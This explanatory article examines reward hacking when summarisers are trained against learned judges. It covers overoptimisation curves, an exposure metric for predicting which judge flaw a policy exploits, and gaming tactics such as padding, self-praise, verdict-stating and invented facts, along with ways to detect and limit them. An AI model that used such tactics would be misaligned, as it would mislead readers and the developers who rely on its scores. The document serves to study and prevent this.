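People disagree, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. If 70% of readers buy after reading a certain summary, the best prediction for each reader is "buy", which matches only 70% of their decisions. If p is the share of readers who choose one of two options after reading a given summary, the highest possible accuracy is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all the summaries.

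Developers often use the rate at which two people agree as the ceiling instead, but this is usually too low. With a 70–30 split, two randomly chosen readers agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although the ceiling is 70%. In general, if two people agree at a rate A, the ceiling C satisfies

$$A\;\le\; C\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If readers agree with each other 75% of the time, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is between 75% and about 85%. The ceiling is 75% if readers are unanimous about half the summaries and evenly split on the rest, and about 85% if they split 85–15 on every summary. A predictor that reaches 75% may therefore look as good as a person when it could still improve by about ten points.

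The accuracy ceiling is much higher for pooled outcomes than for single decisions. If 1,000 people read a summary and 70% buy, a prediction of what the majority does is almost certain to be right. HD-RL's predictor matched 71.0% of single decisions and Jung and An's matched 86.5% of pooled results, so we can't tell from these figures which predictor is better.

No single accuracy threshold suits every task. A reasonable minimum is that the predictor clearly beats both the blank-summary baseline and a simple text classifier. The classifier can be hard to beat, since the one that used sentence embeddings did better than Opus 5.5 on headlines. The comparison also needs enough pairs to detect a difference. With 600 pairs, Jung and An could reliably detect only differences of roughly 4 to 5 points or more between two trained predictors.

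#### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, when it predicts a 70% chance of buying, about 70% of readers buy. To check this, a developer groups the predictions into probability bands and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of readers who bought. The invented example below has 200 decisions per band.

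| Average prediction | Readers who bought | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 12 points |
| 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| 90% | 74% | 16 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each band, is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar a_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of decisions in band b, N the total, p̄_b the average prediction and ā_b the share who bought. Here it is 8.4 points. With 200 decisions in a band, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 points, so the 6-point gap is borderline and the 16-point gap is real.

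This predictor is overconfident. A summary that raises its prediction from 70% to 90% appears to add 20 points but adds only 12. The usual fix is to shrink the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant factor fitted to the data. Halving them turns the five predictions into 25%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75%, all within 4 points of readers' actual choice rates.

The repair doesn't change which option the predictor rates as more likely, so accuracy stays the same and measuring it won't reveal the problem. Calibration can't replace accuracy, because a predictor that always outputs the average purchase rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one.

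#### Errors by text feature

An average also hides mistakes that a policy can easily exploit. Jung and An's test for question marks works for any feature that a program can count, such as length, figures, hedging words, or the position of the first complaint. For pairs of summaries of the same source, the developer computes how strongly the feature correlates with readers' choices and with the predictor's choices.

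An inaccurate predictor will show weaker correlations than the real ones even if its mistakes have nothing to do with the feature. For evenly matched pairs, the correlation to expect is about

$$(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)\times\rho_{\text{actual}}$$

where ρ_actual is the correlation in the readers' choices. For prompted Qwen3-8B on question marks, this is 0.074 × (−0.174), or −0.013. The observed +0.075 is far from that and has the opposite sign, which random mistakes can't explain. For Opus 5.5, the formula gives −0.077, close to the observed −0.072, though a stricter test by Jung and An did find that Opus gave question marks too little weight.

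A feature with the wrong sign deserves more attention than a few points of accuracy, because a policy can add that feature, such as a question mark, to everything it writes. The harm also depends partly on how often the policy produces the feature to begin with.

#### Texts unlike the training data

The last check is to leave out one kind of text during fitting and test on it. When Jung and An removed every pair containing a question mark, a version of their fine-tuned model lost no measurable accuracy on question headlines. When they trained it only on pairs from before late June 2013 and tested it on pairs from 2015, it lost about 4 points. Part of that loss probably came from having less data, since training a simpler classifier on a smaller sample of recent pairs produced more than half of its own drop.

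Useful groups of summaries to hold out when testing the predictor are one product category, one length range, and all the summaries written by one model. The last is closest to what happens in training, because the policy soon develops its own style. It also helps to have people read some summaries that a model wrote specifically to sell the product, and to check whether the predictor still gets their decisions right.

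### Accuracy on ordinary text

Passing these tests shows that a predictor works on texts that nobody wrote to fool it. Suppose one summary in a hundred contains a phrase that makes the predictor badly overrate it. Getting every such summary wrong would lower the predictor's accuracy by only one percentage point. But if training uses groups of eight summaries, about 8% of groups will contain the phrase at least once. Over 3,000 groups, training would reward the phrase about 230 times if it stayed equally common. The actual number would be higher, because each of those updates makes the phrase more common.

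Fine-tuning on real behaviour doesn't remove this danger. Jung and An mention that a model like theirs could serve as a reward, but say this is untested. Longer headlines tended to win in their data (a correlation of 0.118), and the version fine-tuned on click shares gave length somewhat more weight than readers did (0.160). This did little harm on headlines by Upworthy's editors, which were all of roughly normal length. But a policy rewarded by this model could learn to write headlines longer than any in the archive, where there is no click data to show if readers had stopped clicking.

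## How training finds a judge's mistakes

A judge's accuracy is an average over many texts, but training concentrates on the texts with the highest scores. A text can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The table gives invented figures for six summaries of the kettle reviews. The judge scores each summary by predicting what share of its readers will decide correctly.

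| Summary | Readers who decide correctly | Judge's error | Judge's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −5 points | 65% |
| B | 65% | +5 points | 70% |
| C | 60% | −10 points | 50% |
| D | 55% | +20 points | 75% |
| E | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| F | 45% | −10 points | 35% |

The judge's errors average zero across the six summaries, but it ranks D first and also overrates D the most. A developer who keeps D expects 75% of readers to decide correctly but gets 55%, slightly below the 57.5% average from picking a summary at random.

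### Why the top score is usually too high

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let X be a text's true quality and Z the judge's error, so that the score is X̂ = X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a text with score x̂ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

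Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, a summary that scores 30 points above the mean is then 15 points better than a typical summary and overrated by 15 points. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is on average 24 points better and overrated by 6.

In this simple case, choosing by score wastes effort but does no harm, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. Quality can fall only if some errors are much larger than a normal distribution would produce, or if the judge's mistakes depend on what the text contains.

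Suppose one summary in a thousand contains a phrase that fools the judge. The judge scores these summaries 60 points above average, although they are really 30 points below average. All other summaries follow the pattern above, with standard deviations of 10 points. A developer generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection.

| Summaries generated | Chance that the phrase appears | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
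|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8% | +20 | +10 |
| 64 | 6% | +35 | +14 |
| 200 | 18% | +43 | +10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +55 | −11 |

As best-of-n selection chooses from more summaries, the judge's score for the chosen summary keeps rising, but the summary's true quality peaks and then falls below the starting point. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning relies less on chance than best-of-n selection to find the judge's mistakes, because each time a phrase the judge overrates is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

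*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the same effect exactly for a toy policy with only a few possible outputs. When the judge overrated rare, poor outputs, increasing the pressure to score well raised true reward from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. When the judge instead overrated an output that was already common, even a method that could adjust only one parameter exploited the mistake, reaching a score of 0.87 with a true reward of about 0.04.

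The effect of a judge's mistakes also depends on the quality of the responses it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a judge that reverses the ranking of the best responses with one that reverses the ranking of the worst. Mistakes about the best responses can look harmless while the policy is close to its starting point, but results collapse as it moves away. A judge that ranks only the good responses accurately is enough to guide training. Most texts in an accuracy test are of middling quality, so the test gives little information about how well the judge ranks the best responses, which decide the outcome.

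### Summaries that people came to like less

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimisation in real summaries in 2020. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using weaker KL penalties for some to let them move further from the starting model. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by Reddit users.

Light training produced summaries that labellers liked better. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. By the end, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

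Policies trained against this reward model with penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the starting model. The summaries printed as an example of the damage came from a policy at 250. For a 40-token summary, a divergence of 19 means that each token the policy writes is, on geometric average, about 1.6 times as probable as it was under the starting model. At 250, the factor is more than 500. The two final policies, which used a later reward model, ended at 14 and 18.

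Later versions of the reward model did well on direct tests. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the largest reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards long summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference score against the references by about 5 points.

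A judge can also lose accuracy because the texts it scores have changed. ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human writing. On summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, although that policy was never trained with ROUGE as a reward. The learned reward model still agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between those summaries.

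### Measuring the rise and fall

Human comparisons are expensive, which limited how closely anyone could trace this curve. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed. The prompts covered a broad range of written instructions, not only summarisation.

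They measured distance from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence,

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

For best-of-n selection, they calculated the divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.2 for 8 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. (*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit rather than an exact value.) With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed two curves:

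$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how much the proxy's mistakes reduce it later. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best stopping point on each curve is where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
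|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × (d at the peak) |
| KL at which all improvement has gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. It returns to zero at a divergence of 16, or roughly 24 million samples. Halving β would move the peak to a divergence of 16 and double its height.

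Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, and the prediction held. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

#### What changed the curves

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so a policy could train against them for longer before its quality fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on new comparisons would be equally robust to this training, whether that loss came from a larger model or from more data.

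A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. In a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance and ended with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are thin evidence, but the result doesn't support the idea that a small summariser is safer because it is less capable.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it both to improve and to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

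The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance from that model was no better than without the penalty. Its effect was therefore like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, so the penalty might help under others.

#### Why quality falls

The formula for independent errors can't explain the fall, because it predicts that quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may learn that longer answers are always better, and a policy that keeps adding words eventually reaches a length where they stop helping. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments. Jung and An's fine-tuned headline predictor carries the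 same risk.

The gold score came from a model, so these experiments measured only the gap between two models' scores. If the gold model overrated confident prose, as human raters do, its score would rise as the policy exploited that error. The experiments also can't show what happens when a policy deliberately manipulates its judge, which Gao and colleagues thought their models couldn't do. The curves may therefore not hold for more capable policies.

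### What later work confirmed and changed

Quality can also rise and then fall in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too. A quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't stop quality from falling, and might have made matters worse.

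*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger in best-of-n and similar methods. Quality can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, but it can't change direction again. Under those conditions, a developer who has seen quality peak gains nothing by selecting harder.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear formula for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their curves to calculate how many more human decisions would make a longer training run safe.

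Nor do the curves predict which mistake a policy will exploit, because α and β summarise all of a judge's flaws together.

### Which mistake training finds first

Some of the mistakes that training finds are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy that learned to answer questions with fewer than 30 tokens, usually just a phrase introducing reasoning that never followed. Its judge, a 72-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answers, accepted about 90% of these empty responses. Neither the judge's larger size nor a small KL penalty prevented the collapse.

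Testing a judge with empty responses will show that it accepts them, but not that a policy will learn to produce them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict this before training. A flaw can be reinforced only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they multiply the two rates. They call the result the flaw's exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times \hat p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

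Here N is the number of responses in a training step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of responses with the pattern that it wrongly accepts. Exposure is the expected number of rewards per step that go to responses with the pattern at the start of training.

Suppose each step uses 256 responses from the policy. One pattern appears in 2% of responses, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Another appears in 1%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

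| Pattern | Responses per step | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common | 256 × 0.02 = 5.12 | 60% | 3.07 |
| More convincing | 256 × 0.01 = 2.56 | 90% | 2.30 |

Lyu and colleagues would expect the policy to exploit the more common pattern first, because it earns a third more rewards per step and each reward makes it even more common. An audit of the judge alone would rank the more convincing pattern as the greater danger.

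#### Planting the patterns

The test used maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program also checked whether the answers were correct, but its results had no effect on training. Lyu and colleagues took 14 types of worthless response from earlier work, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct, and fake system messages. They measured how often each judge accepted an example of each type across 471 problems.

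The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of its 174,760 responses. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by worthless responses. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. This let them make a pattern rare in one run and common in another while keeping the judge and its weaknesses the same. After fine-tuning, they sampled 4,000 responses to measure how often the policy actually produced each pattern.

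Training ran for 300 steps with GRPO, using eight responses to each of 32 problems per step and no KL penalty. A pattern counted as exploited once the frequency of accepted wrong answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, where "accepted" means the judge marked them correct.

#### How well exposure predicted exploitation

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and was the one the policy produced most often in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

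False-positive rates still help predict whether a pattern will be exploited at all. In the runs with the four main judges, they had an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure's advantage was mainly in predicting which pattern would be exploited first. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't help predict exploitation, with an AUC of 0.379. One verifier was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from, but on hard problems the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

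Six further runs resembled the worked example. Each had two planted patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Before training, Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which pattern the policy would exploit first, and their recorded predictions were correct in all six runs. In one run, the more common pattern appeared in 2.1% of responses, the judge accepted it 61% of the time, and its exposure was 3.3. The other pattern appeared in 0.6% of responses, the judge accepted it 90% of the time, and its exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited the more common pattern by step 60.

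Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation becomes visible. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern had been rewarded 234 to 804 times by that point, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps needed to reach it. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation came earlier than this relationship predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, but still within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

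Blocking the most likely pattern gave only brief protection. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected. The policy exploited another pattern each time, and exposure correctly identified it in three of the four runs. In the two runs where they had blocked the pattern the policy originally exploited, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

#### Later takeovers

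Exposure predicts which mistake appears first, but a different one may eventually become more common. GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. In the worked example, once the more common pattern fills most groups, the average acceptance rate will be close to that pattern's own rate of 60%. The pattern with a 90% acceptance rate then has an advantage, provided the policy still produces it occasionally.

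This happened in three of the four runs that most resembled the example. In those three, the policy began exploiting the more convincing pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern, and had switched to it by step 300. In the fourth run, the more convincing pattern disappeared from the policy's responses before it could take over.

### Why hard problems are more dangerous

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original policy got it right in one or two of eight attempts, and easy if it did so in five to seven. The runs with the four main judges formed 12 matched pairs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

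GRPO's normalisation explains much of this. If a judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response receives the advantage

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

(The 7 appears because this version divides by one less than the group size when it calculates the standard deviation.)

If the judge accepts one response of eight, q is 0.125 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.47. If it accepts six of eight, q is 0.75 and the advantage is √0.292, or about 0.54. A worthless response that the judge accepts therefore has more than four times as much effect when the other seven fail as when five of them are also accepted. Early in the real runs, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted response had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

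The penalty for a rejected response also grows with the number of acceptances. When one response in eight is accepted, each rejected response has an advantage of only −0.35. When six are accepted, it is −1.62. On a hard problem, where few responses are accepted, a worthless response therefore gets a small penalty if it is rejected and a large reward if it is accepted.

To combine these effects, Lyu and colleagues calculated an expected advantage for each pattern, which is proportional to

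$$\hat p\times\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. For a pattern with a 60% acceptance rate, the fraction is 1.0 when q₀ is 20% and about −0.1 when q₀ is 65%. On the easier problems, the policy earns more by answering normally, so training slowly removes the pattern. This measure also named every first exploited pattern in the main and two-pattern runs, and was slightly better than exposure at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all (an AUC of 0.993 against 0.974).

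The hard and easy problems also came from the two source collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The gap in acceptance rates remained when the researchers looked at only one collection, but they didn't train a model on just one.

### From maths answers to summaries

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, one kind of task and 14 known patterns that the researchers planted. In most runs, the planted responses replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. The 12 main runs that showed exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. A larger policy might find flaws that nobody had listed, as the policy in Zhao and Liu's experiment did without planted responses.

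Lyu and colleagues didn't test summaries, so applying their findings to summaries is inference. The two factors should still matter, because a policy can't learn from a phrase it never writes or one that never raises its score. But a predictor of reader decisions gives a probability rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so the false-positive rate would have to be replaced by the average amount by which the predictor overrates summaries with a given feature.

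Some features would probably appear without anyone planting them. A language model rarely answers a maths problem with a stray symbol, but it may well open a product summary with praise. If one kettle summary in five opens this way, about 51 of every 256 will do so from the first training step. Even a small error in how the predictor scores praise would then affect thousands of scores early in training.

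A product might be the equivalent of a hard problem if the predictor scores its honest summaries almost equally. If seven summaries tie and a flattering phrase raises the eighth's score even slightly, the eighth gets the full advantage of 2.47. Ties are likely when most readers have already made up their minds about the price or the brand, and the policy would then learn mainly from the predictor's mistakes.

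## Detecting and reducing gaming during training

A rising reward looks the same in a training log whether the summaries are improving or the policy is exploiting the predictor. To tell the two apart, a developer has to read the summaries, count patterns in them and score them using a method other than the predictor.

### What gaming looks like in a summary

#### Padding and stock phrases

A policy can game the reward by repeating a stock phrase that raises the score slightly on almost any source. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) rewarded a policy when its summary helped a second model fill in key words blanked out of a news article. In one case the policy learned to write every summary as "X talks with Y about the Z". Putting names from the article into this template helped the second model fill a few blanks each time, but the resulting sentence was often false.

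Padding can game the reward in a similar way. In early trials reported in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), summaries grew to as much as five times the target length. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-Modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model asked to list the television shows named in a conversation wrote "How to Get Away" repeatedly. The teacher model whose probabilities served as the reward gave high scores to such outputs.

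Simple counts catch much of this. Laban and colleagues kept the last 100 summaries and flagged any word that appeared in the same position in more than half of them, as well as any summary that repeated a three-word sequence. Length should be checked for decreases as well as increases, because some rewards favour saying less. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a policy when the source supported its summary. Their smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the references, since a summary with fewer details was less likely to be judged unsupported.

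#### Stating the answer

If a summary states what the reader will choose, it can sway a model that predicts that choice. "Most buyers will be glad they chose this kettle" gives no evidence about the kettle, but it might raise the predicted chance of a purchase more than an accurate line about boiling time. The LinkedIn summaries that called a member highly relevant to any job worked the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies self-praise, a similar tactic in which a response commends its own quality.

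To test whether verdicts are raising a summary's score, a developer can delete them and score the summary again. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.60 although every fact is still there, the verdicts accounted for a quarter of the original score. Verdicts may sway human readers too, so the developer also needs to show some people the summary with and without them.

#### Invented facts

A false claim that the kettle has a five-year guarantee would raise the predicted chance of a purchase, and a predictor that never sees the reviews can't detect that the claim is false. Even a judge that sees the source can miss such additions. Raters found unsupported content in 39 of 100 summaries from Roit and colleagues' best policy, and in 28 of those the problem was a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary described a Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the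 article didn't give his post. The judge had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it had already learned some of the added facts in training.

A developer can test a summary by splitting it into single claims and having a checker look for each one in the source. The checker might rely on its own knowledge instead, so the developer can require it to copy out the supporting passage, then use a program to confirm that the passage appears in the source.

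#### Wording that only one predictor decodes

A policy may also learn phrases that change one predictor's output but mean little to other models or people. This doesn't always happen, as most of RLPF's gain carried over to a second predictor. A developer can test for it by having another model paraphrase the summaries and scoring the results. Suppose training raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.80, but the average for paraphrases rises only from 0.53 to 0.62. Only 0.09 of the 0.25 gain then remains after paraphrasing. The developer should check that the paraphrases kept all the facts, because losing a warning, for example, would also change the score. A good paraphrase also keeps any invented facts, so this test doesn't replace the claim check.

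#### The judge's favourite style

Judges can favour length, flattery or a particular layout regardless of content. They may also prefer text that resembles their own, which is a particular risk when the policy and the judge come from the same model family. A judge from another family is the natural check, though it may have the same biases. Wang and colleagues trained two policies, one with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise and one without the bonus. On a test of following instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, at 10.5 to 8.5. They suspect that the evaluator favoured the same patterns as the training judge.

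### A second judge and a few readers

A held-out judge, one that never supplies the reward, is the most general check because it doesn't require guessing what form the gaming will take. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this check every 20 steps while training models to answer medical and science questions. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, marked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. For the check, both GPT-4o mini and the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked answers to a separate set of questions.

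On the medical questions, both scores rose until around step 240, when the held-out score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the held-out score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues look for the two curves moving in opposite directions. They don't interpret the size of the gap between the judges, since a stricter judge will always give lower marks. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve by a constant amount, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises.

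They concede that a held-out judge could produce the same pattern if its errors changed as the policy changed. Two judges can also share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their disagreement.

Yang and colleagues didn't use the held-out judge as the reward because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. A run of 600 steps with 256 summaries each would need 153,600 calls to the training judge. Checking 200 summaries every 20 steps would add only 6,000 calls to the held-out judge, but at 20 times the price, they would cost as much as 120,000 calls to the training judge. Halving the number of checks, or the number of summaries in each, would halve that cost.

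The second, held-out judge should also answer a different question from the first. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that strong judges given the training rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without a rubric preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. A better judge can't correct for a failure that its question leaves out. For the kettle, a developer might ask the second judge which summary omits something a buyer would want to know, as well as whether the reader will buy.

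#### Plotting reward against human results

Some failures will go undetected by every model, so a few people need to read summaries throughout training, but small samples are noisy. If 200 people read summaries from each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and about 60% of them decide correctly, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints is roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 5-point fall would take around 1,500 readers per checkpoint.

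It is more practical to collect a modest number of readers' decisions at every checkpoint and plot the results against the reward over the whole run. Ten checkpoints with 200 readers each give 2,000 decisions for judging the trend. Using the same products at each checkpoint removes the noise caused by some products being harder to judge than others.

#### How quickly gaming takes hold

Wang and colleagues measured the onset of gaming by building it into the judge. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature:

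$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each bonus, once on instruction following and once on health questions, and gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures had both crossed their thresholds: the average gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the feature. Because the result depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common answer.

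On the instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the favoured words at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The order matched how closely each feature had gone together with good responses during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{g\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-g)}$$

where g is the share of good responses that have the feature and p is the share of the other responses that have it. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is commoner in good responses. The ratios were 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. Training on honest quality makes a feature more common if it tends to accompany good work, and the policy then collects the bonus more often. Exposure doesn't take this link with good work into account.

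In five of six runs with artificial bonuses, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exact step counts won't carry over to summaries, but the speed is still a useful warning. A developer who checks every few hundred steps would probably discover gaming only after it had spread through most of the output.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard, and developers can use it without knowing what the policy might exploit. It takes some memory and computing, since the starting model has to assign a probability to every summary the policy writes. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping training early. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried several penalty strengths (β) on summaries of Reddit posts, using a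 larger reward model in place of human judgment. With β at 0.001, quality collapsed under every method they compared at that setting. With β at 0.01, quality in an ordinary run of their smallest policy still peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell.

A stronger penalty isn't always the safer choice. Roit and colleagues used a weighted reward:

$$r=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{supported}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

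Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the penalty for moving away from the starting model, from 0.11 to 0.25 per unit of reward. Human raters found 57% of summaries fully supported by the source with the weaker penalty and 39% with the stronger one. They also rated the weaker-penalty summaries more relevant and more concise. The two policies also differed in how random their word choice was, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But the starting model was trained on news summaries that their sources often didn't support, and a strong penalty preserves the starting model's faults as well as its strengths.

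### Length terms and simple rules

Li, Xu and colleagues brought their overlong summaries under control with a reward for hitting a target length:

$$R_{\text{len}}=\exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}}-L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

where L is the summary's length in tokens. A summary of exactly the right length earns 1, one twice as long earns 0.37 and one five times as long earns 0.02. The formula discourages a policy from starting to drift, but it has little force once the drift has gone far. Growing from the target to twice the target costs 0.63, while growing from five times to six times costs only 0.01. An empty summary earns 0.37, the same as one of double length, so another part of the reward has to make content worth writing.

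*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) describes a summariser whose reader is a model rather than a person. The summariser condenses the working of this second model, the solver, part-way through a maths problem, and the solver continues from the summary. The full reward compares the solver's predictions after reading the summary with its predictions after reading all of its earlier working, and subtracts a fixed penalty if the summary reaches a 512-token limit.

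| Summariser | Median summary length | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 502 tokens | 55.3% |
| Trained on the length penalty alone | 139 tokens | 48.1% |
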